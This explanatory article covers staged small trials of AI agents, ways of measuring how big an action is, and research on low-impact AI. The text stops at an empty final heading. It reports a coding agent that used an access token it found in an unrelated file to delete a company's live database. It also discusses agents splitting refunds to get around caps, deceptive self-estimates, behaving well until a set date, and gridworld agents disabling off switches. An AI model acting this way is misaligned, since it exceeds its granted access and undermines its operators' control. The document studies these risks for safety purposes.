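# Testing AI actions on a small scale first, and using observed results to decide when an action is too big

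## Why try an AI's actions small first

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by sending messages, running code, changing records or moving money. Organisations that use agents often let them act on a small scale first, then use the results to decide how much more to allow. The practice is older than AI agents. Software engineers commonly release a new version of a program to a small share of users first, because no test environment fully matches real use. There is a further reason to start small with agents, because an agent's mistake may be a payment that has already left the account, whereas a person can still ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot.

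### Terms, and a shop that pays refunds

There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, lists what most definitions share: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. An *action* is one thing an agent does that changes something outside itself, so deleting a customer's file is an action but reading it is not. The *size* of an action is how much it can affect, measured in a stated unit such as euros, records, people or machines.

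A *small trial* is real use in which someone deliberately keeps the size, number or reach of the actions low. A *limit* is the size above which an action counts as "big" and the agent may not take it on its own authority. A *stage* is one step in a planned expansion of that use, with its own limits and condition for moving on.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers complaints and may grant refunds of up to 20 euros, while staff decide on anything larger. The shop is considering raising the cap to 100, 500 or 2,000 euros, at a volume of 10,000 refunds a month. The action is a refund, its size is the amount in euros, and the cap is the limit. The shop has good records of how the agent handles 20-euro refunds but none for larger ones, where the goods, the customers and the temptation to cheat may all be different.

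### Three meanings of "small"

People who advise starting small sometimes mean limiting how many people the AI's actions affect. For example, the shop could set the cap at 2,000 euros but let the agent serve only one customer in twenty.

"Small" can also mean that the agent has little authority. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use, ranks them by authority. At Level 0 the agent works only in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. At Level 1 it may find and summarise information, and at Level 2 it may prepare actions that a person must approve. At Level 3 it may carry out limited actions by itself, and at Level 4 whole approved workflows. *CAGE-1* advises most companies to begin at Levels 1 and 2. IMDA divides authority into the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions allow and its freedom to choose among them. An agent with many powerful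 tools may still need a person's consent at each step.

The last meaning of "small" is that each action is small in itself, as with the shop's current cap of 20 euros per refund. This can mislead when there are many actions, because with 10,000 refunds a month the agent could still pay out as much as 200,000 euros.

In practice, organisations combine different meanings of "small". GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. According to IMDA, it limited the first phase to its own employees, barred the assistants from connecting to outside tool servers, and used them only on non-critical systems that held less data.

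### The usual stages

Guides to deployment vary in their number of stages but follow much the same order. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with replays of known failures, then moves through simulation, sandboxed tools, a read-only run on live cases and a limited release. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on systems that learn by trial and error, gives a similar sequence.

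In *simulation*, the agent acts on a model of the world. Qi and colleagues describe mock websites, documents and emails with traps planted in them, and imitation tools that let testers safely see whether an agent tries to delete records or transfer money. Testers can also stage situations that rarely come up in live use. But a simulation may not resemble the real system closely enough, and sometimes making it realistic would be unsafe. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance on running large services, gives the example of artificial traffic that might cause a billing system to charge real credit cards. Engineers can leave out the dangerous parts, but then those parts go untested.

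In *shadow mode*, the agent only records what it would do in real cases, while the existing system or staff still make the decisions. The shop would have the agent propose a refund for each complaint, let a clerk settle the complaint as usual, and compare the two amounts. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) applies such a comparison to new versions of software components, measuring the distance between the old and new versions' outputs on the same live input. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) ranks shadow mode as the most important discipline in a 90-day plan for small and medium-sized companies. Shadow mode can expose problems such as missing data, fragile links between systems, unnecessary escalations, and corrections that employees had been making without anyone's knowledge.

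However, customers don't receive shadow refunds, so they don't react to them. If customers learn that the agent pays 90 euros for a photograph of a cracked plate, they may send more photographs, and the shop will discover this only when the agent issues real refunds.

That is the job of a *canary release*, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it. A small part of the service gets the change, the rest serves as the comparison, and engineers go ahead or turn back according to the difference. With agents there are many ways to keep a canary narrow. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists the following:

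- the share of requests that go to the new version
- the users or client organisations exposed to it
- the classes of tools it may use
- the maximum number of tool calls
- the kinds of data it may touch
- the time it may run
- the budget it may consume

Lonkar thinks splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. If an agent changes records or sets off outside processes, it may be better to keep it in shadow mode or require approval before it acts. Following this advice, the shop would have a clerk approve the larger refunds for a while before letting any through unchecked. Lonkar has not tested his proposed framework on a working agent.

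*Wider use* comes last. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it begins only after the team has tested its monitoring and its means of going back to the old system. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody should claim more for a system than the highest stage it has been through can support. For example, good shadow results show that the agent's proposals resemble the clerks' decisions, but not that the shop will be better off when the agent pays.

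Very few agents have evidence from the later stages, at least among those built to help run online services. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 such systems, all built on language models. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight restrictions. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison of outcomes in live use. The case for stages therefore rests more on engineering experience and a simple calculation than on measured results with agents.

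### The argument as a calculation

The arithmetic is as follows:

expected loss = failure rate × number of actions × loss per failure

Google gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it 5% of the traffic instead of all of it cuts failures from 20% of all requests to 1% (20% of 5%), because the harm is proportional to the exposure. Google describes this as a very simple model, based on the assumptions that load is even and that engineers detect and undo the fault about equally fast in both cases.

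Suppose the agent would get either 0.2% or 5% of larger refunds wrong, and the shop cannot tell which. The table gives the monthly loss if the agent handles all 10,000 refunds and every wrong one costs the full cap. Most refunds would be smaller than the cap, so these figures are upper limits.

| Cap | Loss per month at 0.2% wrong | Loss per month at 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 400 euros | 10,000 euros |
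| 100 euros | 2,000 euros | 50,000 euros |
| 500 euros | 10,000 euros | 250,000 euros |
| 2,000 euros | 40,000 euros | 1,000,000 euros |

The shop chooses the cap and knows the number of refunds, but it doesn't know the failure rate. A small trial lets it estimate that rate while limiting its losses. Suppose a cap of 2,000 euros would save 60,000 euros a month in staff time. The shop would gain a net 20,000 euros a month if the agent is good and lose a net 940,000 if it is bad. At even odds, raising the cap costs 460,000 euros a month on average, so without more information the shop should leave the cap alone. If it can first find out whether the agent is good, and raises the cap only if it is, the shop gains 10,000 euros a month on average, minus the cost of finding out.

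Testing an AI agent on small refunds first keeps the cost of its mistakes modest. Among 300 refunds, a bad agent would get about 15 wrong and a good one would probably get none or one wrong, so the trial is large enough to tell them apart. Finer distinctions take far more cases, because rare failures seldom turn up in small samples. If each refund can be as large as 2,000 euros, the bad agent's mistakes could cost the shop up to about 30,000 euros. A limit of 100 euros per refund reduces that to about 1,500. Even if all 300 refunds went wrong, the shop would lose at most 30,000 euros with the lower limit, compared with 600,000 with the higher one.

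The trial is useful only if its result could change the decision. If the shop plans to raise the cap whatever happens, running the trial wastes money.

The different meanings of "small" also affect different parts of the formula. Exposing only a few customers lowers the number of actions, a low cap lowers the loss per failure, and requiring approval lowers the failure rate, provided the approver actually checks.

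### Four conditions

The argument for trying an action small first works only if the failure also occurs at small scale, and some failures do not. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour would miss them. Similarly, someone who would never forge a shop receipt for 20 euros may well forge one for 2,000.

Somebody must also notice the failure in time. In Google's example, the faulty release raises the overall error rate to only 1%, which engineers might not be able to distinguish from ordinary errors. They see the fault plainly once they measure the canary separately. The trial must also last at least as long as a single job, which can take hours. The shop has a harder problem because some of its errors are less visible than others. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses will complain within days, but few customers will report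 a refund they were not owed. The shop will find those errors only if staff check a sample of the refunds the agent granted.

Any loss from a small trial has to be bearable. Google's calculation covers failed requests and expressly leaves out incidents such as data leaks. This exception is serious because an agent that serves 5% of customers may still be able to read every customer's records. Going back to the old version may not help either because, as Lonkar points out, it restores the agent's configuration but does not undo what the agent did in the outside world. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues want an agent's first actions to be frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. Refunds are frequent but only partly reversible, because a customer can refuse when the shop asks for its money back.

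Finally, the result must carry over to the larger scale, which it may not do if the people, tasks or incentives change. IMDA suggests giving agents to trained or experienced users first, which makes the trial safer but less like the later use it is supposed to predict. The shop faces the same trade-off. A trial capped at 100 euros would cost little but would miss the forged receipts for 2,000 euros. Allowing a few refunds of up to 2,000 euros would expose the forgeries, but each mistake at that size would cost twenty times as much.

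### What caution costs

Small trials take time. Google advises running only one canary at a time, so a team that releases daily cannot let each canary last a week. When IMDA published its account in May 2026, about seven months after GovTech's first phase, GovTech was only beginning the second, which extends the coding assistants to other agencies and then to contractors.

Delay also means going without the benefits of a good agent. On the invented figures, three extra months of caution with a good agent cost the shop 60,000 euros, far more than the roughly 1,200 this agent would lose in the 300-refund trial at full size. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a similar opportunity cost in reliability work, where engineers reducing risk are not building anything for users. It treats the right level of risk as something to choose. Lonkar likewise leaves it to the system's owner to weigh the cost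 of testing against slower decisions and missed improvements.

A small trial can also harm the people in it. In Google's example, one request in five fails for canary users, although the overall error rate is only 1%. The shop's formula similarly leaves out harm to customers, because it counts only money that the shop pays out by mistake. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer 400 euros for a broken washing machine, the customer bears the whole loss, and the formula omits it unless the shop counts wrong refusals as failures and puts a price on them.

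## How to measure the size of an action

The shop limits refunds by amount, which it can check before the agent pays each one. Other actions, such as deleting files, emailing customers or changing a server's settings, have no price, so anyone who wants to limit them must first decide what to measure. The candidates are money, records changed, people reached, machines touched, running time, speed, the number of copies acting at once, and whether anyone can undo the result.

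### What each measure captures

*Money* is a good measure when the harm is itself a payment. The shop can add amounts together, compare them with its savings and check them in the bank's records. But this measure leaves out what customers lose when the agent wrongly refuses them.

*Records changed* is a useful measure for agents that work on files and databases. The number can be far larger than the user intended. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) gave an example in a submission to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only emails that meet both conditions. The agent deletes every email that meets either one. If there are 1,000 emails from last month, 400 from that person and 30 in both groups, the user wanted to lose 30 emails and loses 1,370. Counting the selected emails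 before deleting them would expose the mistake. However, a count gives every record the same weight, and changing a single record matters a great deal if it holds the bank details for the shop's own income.

Counting *people reached* includes people who never dealt with the agent, but it doesn't show how badly each person is affected. A misprinted newsletter, for example, may reach 30,000 people and hurt nobody. The count also depends on knowing every way an agent can reach someone. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which a count of sent emails would miss.

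*Machines touched* is a natural measure for agents that install software or manage servers, but it leaves out what depends on each machine. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. According to the founder's account, relayed in NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete one storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. That volume held both the database and its backups. The action was minimal when measured by machines touched, but it left car-rental operators without their booking records.

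The deletion took nine seconds, so it would also have counted as small by *running time*. Running time is useful for measuring how long an agent works without anyone stepping in, but it doesn't measure how much the agent affects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy even for autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in less time.

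*Speed* matters because it determines how much an agent can do before a person reacts. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At about 466 files a second, a user who noticed the fault after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,600 files. The shop's agent pays about 14 refunds an hour on average. If a fault made it pay a 20-euro refund every second, the shop would lose 72,000 euros an hour without any refund exceeding the cap. Speed alone is a poor measure of harm, since a fast agent may be doing something trivial.

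The *number of copies* acting at once is easy to overlook, because each copy may stay within its own limit. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one fault can appear in all of them. Suppose that 100 copies each have a 5% chance of misreading a new returns policy. If their errors were independent, about five copies would get it wrong. If they all run on one model and read the same text, their errors will tend to coincide. The average is still five, but there could be a 5% chance that all 100 are wrong.

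Copies can also cause harm together even when none of them makes a mistake. It is harmless for one customer's agent to move savings to another bank, but if a great many agents did so in the same hour, their customers' bank could run short of cash. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses such "agent bank runs" and adds that structural risks of this kind are still mostly theoretical.

### Whether anyone can undo it

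An action is *reversible* if someone can undo it at a known cost and within a known time. Reversibility often depends more on the system around the agent than on the action. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer that deleting a volume through the company's programming interface was immediate and permanent. Volumes deleted through Railway's web dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours. An agent using the programming interface could therefore permanently delete a volume that a person using the dashboard could have recovered.

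PocketOS got its data back, but nobody could have counted on that when the agent acted. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Railway's admission that, until that week, its interface had offered no way to undo such a deletion. It would therefore be wrong to call the deletion reversible just because the data was later recovered. The deletion still caused harm. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours, and PocketOS's customers spent part of that time rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

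An irreversible action can still be small. For example, a polite email to one customer cannot be unsent, but this rarely matters. It is therefore better to use reversibility alongside a measure of amount than in place of one.

By the PocketOS founder's account, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and did not check. A size limit based on the agent's own estimate would not have helped. The size has to come from another source, such as the database's count of matching records or a list of everything a token can reach. PocketOS's staff had created the token to manage web domains, but it also carried permission to delete volumes.

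### Why the shop needs several measures

Suppose the shop also gives its agent tools for writing to customers and tidying up old files. The table compares four actions the agent might then take.

| Action | Money paid at once | Records changed | Customers affected | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 500 euros | 500 euros | 1 | 1 | Only if the customer agrees |
| Refusal of a justified 400-euro claim | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes, if someone notices |
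| Email promising every customer a 10-euro refund | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | No |
| Deletion of old complaint files | 0 | 12,000 | Unknown | Yes, while a backup exists |

A cap of 20 euros stops only the first of these. The email passes because sending it costs nothing, yet it may commit the shop to paying 300,000 euros. A limit on the number of customers affected would stop the email. No sensible limit on size would stop the refusal, because it is small by every measure in the table.

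The simplest remedy is to set a separate limit for each measure and treat an action as big if it exceeds any of them. With a single combined score, the shop would have to decide how many euros one affected customer is worth, and an action that is dangerous on one measure could still pass because it scores low on the rest. However, each separate limit sends more cases to staff. The shop might reasonably keep limits on money, customers and irreversible actions, and ignore running time, which is a poor measure of a refund's size.

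### Splitting a large action into small ones

Fifty refunds of 20 euros to one account cost as much as one refund of 1,000 euros. If the shop checks each refund on its own, all fifty pass. The shop therefore needs a *cumulative budget*, a limit on the total size of many actions over a period.

The shop could allow each customer 100 euros in refunds in any 30 days, which would stop a cheat after the fifth refund. With a budget for each calendar month instead, the same customer could collect 100 euros on 31 January and another 100 the next day.

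A cheat might instead open fifty customer accounts and claim 20 euros on each. Every account then stays far below its budget. The scheme would not stand out in the shop's monthly total either, since 1,000 euros is only half a percent of the 200,000 the agent may pay out in a month. Adding up refunds by the bank account that receives them would reveal it. The monthly total is still worth limiting, because the limit catches faults that make the agent slightly too generous to everyone.

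An agent can also split a large action into smaller ones over the course of a single case. For example, a customer complains about a damaged 1,000-euro sofa, and the agent, which isn't allowed to refund that much at once, grants one partial refund after another. A 30-day budget won't stop these refunds if they are spread over a year. The shop has to add up the whole sequence, meaning all the actions that serve one outcome, which here is everything it has given the customer for that complaint. The total should include vouchers and free replacements as well as refunds, or the agent could get around the limit by switching between them.

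An agent can get around a cap without setting out to cheat. Anthropic observes in its submission that agents are useful because they find paths the user did not spell out, and that the same ability produces some of the harm. An agent told to satisfy a customer under a 20-euro cap may make repeated payments because that works. If several copies of the agent are running, they must all draw on one shared budget, because ten copies with separate budgets could pay ten times the intended total.

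### Counting steps instead

The measures so far require knowing what an action affects. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes counting the actions an agent takes in a row before a person steps in, which doesn't require that knowledge. The proposal is about extreme risks, up to human extinction, but the reasoning also applies to smaller ones.

Osogami first explains the weaknesses of other measures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold misses agents whose ability comes mainly from the computing they do while working on a task. This later computing is hard to count because several agents may share it, and one agent may store results that another uses. Judging an agent by the state of the world around it also fails, because nobody can observe the whole state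 or list in advance every condition that might lead to catastrophe. The agent's actions, by contrast, are visible, and its designers choose which ones it can take.

Under the rule, an agent may take T actions in a row if there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After that it must stop or continue under a person's supervision. Once sequences of length T have built up a good record, the limit can rise again. Only actions that affect the outside world need to be counted, so the agent may reason for any length of time. When several agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly, as a graph of who passed what to whom. Developers would give a regulator the list of permitted actions, the maximum sequence length, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

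A small trial can be limited by number of steps instead of euros. Software can count actions without interpreting them, and the limit also covers sequences of actions that are dangerous in combination. Many organisations already do something similar. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The main weakness of counting actions is that the count ignores how large each one is. To settle a complaint, the refund agent makes a payment and writes to the customer, which is two outward actions whether the payment is 20 euros or 2,000. The count also misses splitting, because fifty complaints of 20 euros each appear as fifty short sequences unless someone has already linked them. It also depends on how the tools are designed. Deleting 48,000 files is one action if the agent has a command for deleting a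 folder, and 48,000 if it must delete them one at a time.

Osogami accepts that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and argues only that the range of dangerous sequences grows with it. The proposal also assumes that no single permitted action can cause a catastrophe, so designers must first remove any that could. This condition is hard to meet even for ordinary business risks. At PocketOS, one command did the damage, and the company had not known that its agent could issue it. Limits on length can therefore supplement limits on single actions but not replace them.

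Testers also cannot literally meet the demand for evidence on *all* shorter sequences. An agent with only ten permitted actions has ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. Testers can try only a tiny sample, and they have to assume that the rest are similar and that one more step changes little. Osogami states these kinds of assumptions openly and wants empirical studies to check them. He also warns that an advanced agent might behave well until some fixed date, when it is already in use. A clean record on shorter sequences would not protect against that. He has no solution for agents that happen to act together without communicating.

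*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role rather than by counting steps. As autonomy rises, the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The levels show the shop who might catch a mistake, but they don't measure the size of the mistake. A clerk who approves each refund is an approver whether the refund is 20 euros or 2,000.

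### Scoring actions by judgement

Where there is no common unit, researchers have tried rating actions. Stein examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of use over those 16 months. To judge how much was at stake, Stein matched the tools to occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs. O\*NET includes a score from 0 to 100, based on a survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Stein counts scores above 75 as high stakes. Most tools that change something, such as those for editing files, scored in the middle range, while tools for financial trades scored high.

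The method works across very different kinds of action, unlike a count of euros or records. However, it scores the occupation rather than the particular action, so a trade of 5 euros gets the same score as a trade of 5 million. The usage figures come from downloads, which show that someone installed a tool but not how often an agent called it.

Anthropic's February 2026 study scored individual agent actions, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (an agent's individual requests to use a tool) from businesses that build on its models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong, and 10 meant possible substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged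 their scores.

Most calls scored low on risk. Showing patients' medical records to users who asked for them averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, and installing fixes on live web applications scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

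These numbers are somewhat reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and we cannot tell from the two percentages whether the safeguards covered those actions or mostly covered reversible ones. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, the long sequences that worry Osogami get the least supervision.

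Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the scores. Claude rated the use of Claude without fixed criteria for each point on the scale, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. The scores are therefore better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Claude often identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 80% figure as an upper bound. Some of the actions, including the cryptocurrency trades, may have been simulations.

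The most serious gap for setting limits is that Anthropic could see only single calls in this traffic and could not reliably join them into sequences. Fifty refunds of 20 euros would have appeared in the sample, if at all, as separate low-risk actions. A company that runs its own agent can do better by recording which calls belong to which case.

### When effects grow faster than size

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if doubling the size more than doubles the effect. For example, a board that sticks out from a wall, supported only at the wall, becomes twice as stiff if its width is doubled but eight times as stiff if its thickness is doubled. Someone who had only tried wider boards would badly misjudge the effect of a thicker one.

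A simple formula describes such cases:

effect = c × size^k

Here c is a constant and k is the *scaling exponent*. If k is 1, the effect grows in proportion to the size, as with the board's width. For thickness, k is 3, because doubling the thickness multiplies the effect by 8, which is 2³. Informal online discussion has suggested keeping an AI's actions low in impact by putting an upper bound on k, so that the agent avoids actions whose effects grow steeply with size. This idea still lacks a rigorous definition.

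Two small trials are enough for a first estimate of k:

k = log(effect₂ / effect₁) / log(size₂ / size₁)

Suppose an action of size 10 has an effect of 1, and an action of size 20 has an effect of 8. Fitting the formula effect = c × sizeᵏ to these results gives k = log 8 / log 2 = 3 and c = 1 / 10³ = 0.001. At size 100, the formula predicts an effect of 1,000, while simple proportion predicts 10. If the largest tolerable effect is 125, the size limit should be 50, because 0.001 × 50³ = 125. Simple proportion would set the limit at 1,250, where the formula predicts an effect of almost two million.

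The same calculation applies to refunds. If 0.2% of refunds are wrong whatever the cap, losses grow in proportion to the cap and k is 1. But larger refunds may attract more cheating. Suppose the shop loses 400 euros a month at a cap of 20 euros and 1,600 at a cap of 40. Then k is 2, and the shop would lose 250,000 euros a month at a cap of 500. At that cap, the agent would be getting 5% of refunds wrong, up from 0.2% at a cap of 20 euros. Losses may grow with the number of refunds at a different exponent. If that exponent is close to 1, the shop can offer small refunds to more customers with less risk than it would take by raising the cap.

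Small measurement errors matter more when the shop forecasts the effects of much larger actions. If the effect at size 20 were really 6 or 10 instead of 8, the forecast for size 100 would be about 385 or 2,100 instead of 1,000. The size limit for an effect of 125 would change much less, from 50 to about 65 or 43. An estimated exponent is therefore more reliable for predicting the effect of the next modest increase than that of a large one.

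An agent that estimates its own exponent, and gets more freedom when the estimate is low, could gain that freedom through error or deception. The shop can avoid this by calculating k from its payment records. In the informal discussion, the idea seemed most useful for an agent that already accepts human correction and needs some common sense about which experiments to try.

Two trials cannot show that the formula is wrong, because some curve of this form passes through any two positive results. A third trial at size 30 would test it, because the effect there should be 27 if the formula is right. Even a perfect match would not rule out a sudden jump at larger sizes. Measuring the board's stiffness, however carefully, does not reveal the load at which it will snap. Similarly, forged receipts may appear in the shop only once the cap reaches 500 euros.

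## What counts as a big effect in research on low-impact AI

The shop can limit refunds by euros, records or customers because it knows roughly which harms it wants to avoid. Researchers on *low-impact AI* are working on the harder problem of finding a general definition of a small effect that would restrain a very capable AI even from harms nobody thought to list. Most of this work is theoretical, but it includes some experiments and a method for raising an AI's permitted impact step by step.

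### Limiting side effects without listing them

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, cites the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms keep multiplying and filling a cauldron that is already full. In a modern version, someone tells an AI to paint all cars pink. The AI uses microscopic machines that copy themselves, and they keep doing so after every car is pink.

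A list of forbidden effects would be incomplete, because which changes matter depends on human values, and these are too many and too intricate to write down in full. The list may also fail as soon as the AI becomes able to affect something new that isn't on it. Researchers working on low-impact AI hope that "have few side effects" is easier to define, or to teach, than "have no bad side effects".

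A simple definition of impact, such as the number of things an action affects, can fail to distinguish big effects from small ones, because every action affects everything at least slightly. Even a twitching thumb exerts a tiny gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy. If an AI is penalized for each thing it affects, all actions get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty has no influence on which one it chooses. Arbital adds that testers might not notice this problem with a weak AI, whose crude picture of the world includes few consequences of its actions. The penalty would seem to work until the AI understood the world better.

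A finer measure would add up how far every atom ends up from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. An AI that had to cure cancer while keeping this total low might kill other people to keep the death rate unchanged. It might also take control of the weather, or of its programmers, to keep them as they would have been without its action. Any action eventually changes the weather, so deliberately causing a hurricane would add little to the total. Counting only the effects that the AI can foresee would solve the weather problem, but the AI might then release a poison as long as it could not tell who would be hurt.

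The hardest cases are effects that people want. If an AI cures cancer, patients notice that they feel better, hospitals lose income and the population grows. The designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but that would also exempt the machines that keep copying themselves after painting the cars. To tell these consequences apart, it seems the designers must judge which are good, which is the judgement they were trying to avoid. Yudkowsky leaves open whether they can do it any other way.

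### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a general form that later work has kept:

U = u − μ × penalty

The AI tries to maximise U, where u measures how well it does its task, the penalty measures its impact, and μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how heavily impact counts. The AI can get close to the maximum possible u without extreme measures. The penalty has no upper limit, so a large enough impact always outweighs success at the task.

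The penalty compares the world in which someone switches the AI on with the world in which it stays off. To make the second world a real possibility, the start signal travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The designers then choose a huge number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices in Shanghai. The AI estimates the probability of each combination of values, once with itself on and once with itself off:

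penalty = the largest value of |P(combination | on) − P(combination | off)|

If one combination has a probability of 3% with the AI on and 1% with it off, and no other differs by more, the penalty is 0.02. The AI uses its own forecasts, so nobody has to measure the quantities. The idea is that an AI could not seize great power without disturbing some of those quantities.

Using probabilities also keeps the penalty low for large effects that are too chaotic to predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. Nobody could have predicted which way the breakfast would affect the result, so the forecasts are about the same with the AI on or off.

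However, the formula can miss a big effect when there are very many combinations. Suppose a billion are equally likely with the AI off, and a completely different billion are equally likely with it on. The AI has changed which combinations are possible, but no single probability has moved by more than one in a billion. Adding up the differences, rather than taking the largest, would reveal the change.

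The paper also suggests measuring how easily someone could later detect that the AI had been turned on. A 19th-century Londoner who left no trace probably had little impact. By this measure, the AI's impact is greater when an ideal observer needs less data about the future to tell that it was turned on.

A low-impact AI must still do something useful. Its designers could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour, skipping useful behaviour. There may be no safe setting, because news that an AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the future of AI. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a forum post, argues that the AI's existence alone could have such effects.

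An impact penalty can exempt a specific success. Suppose an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random device picks instead if the AI is off. The penalty compares worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the chosen stock beat all the others, which would happen one time in a thousand by luck. The AI can therefore make that outcome more likely without a penalty, but it is still penalized for any other difference it makes. People must know in advance exactly which success they want, which is easier for a stock pick than for most of an agent's work.

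### Measuring what the agent could still achieve

Later research focused on changes in what an agent can do rather than changes in the world. *Deducing impact*, an illustrated essay, intuitively describes impact as a difference from what was expected. Learning that the Sun will not explode therefore has no impact on people who never thought it would. Some events matter only to agents with particular goals, while others, such as being stranded on another planet, matter to almost anyone.

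*Attainable utility preservation*, developed by Alex Turner and co-authors, turns this into a formula. The designers give the agent its task and also a set of other goals, which it does not pursue. They use these only to see how much each action would change the agent's ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward(s, a) = reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)

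Here s is the current situation, a is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on the i-th of n other goals if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count, Σ adds up the changes over all n goals, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. Some versions divide the penalty by a measure of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so that the units do not matter.

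Suppose the shop wants its agent to free disk space. The agent can delete the archive of old complaints, which earns a reward of 4, or compress it, which earns 3. The table gives invented scores for three other goals.

| Other goal | After doing nothing | After deleting | After compressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about old complaints | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Send the newsletter | 6 | 6 | 6 |
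| Store new product photographs | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Average change | 0 | 3.67 | 1 |

With λ at 0, the agent deletes the archive. With λ at 1, deleting scores 0.33 and compressing scores 2, so the agent compresses. With λ at 5, both score below zero and the agent does nothing. With λ at 1 or 5, the agent keeps the complaint files without a rule telling it to, but only because one of the other goals depends on them.

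The agent is penalised even for making room for photographs because the designers fear growth in its power, and an agent that collects money, permissions or copies of itself becomes better at nearly every goal. Disabling its off switch also brings a large penalty. An agent that is off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch raises its score on nearly every goal.

Turner and co-authors first tested the method in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares. In one, the shortest route to the target pushes a box into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. In another, a person walks back and forth across the agent's path. In a third, the agent will soon be shut off unless it disables a switch. An agent that maximized only its reward trapped the box, ran into the person and disabled the switch. An agent with the penalty avoided all three,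 even though its other goals were random and nobody had specified that boxes, people or switches mattered.

These worlds were small enough for a computer to calculate the scores almost exactly. A later test used SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules and one disturbance can spread a long way. The agent had to build or remove patterns without wrecking others. Using only one randomly generated goal, it completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, though its performance fell modestly. This is encouraging because the method did not need a carefully chosen list of goals. However, SafeLife is still a simulation, where the side effects are damaged patterns of cells and the agent has no contact with people who might react to it.

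### How much impact to allow

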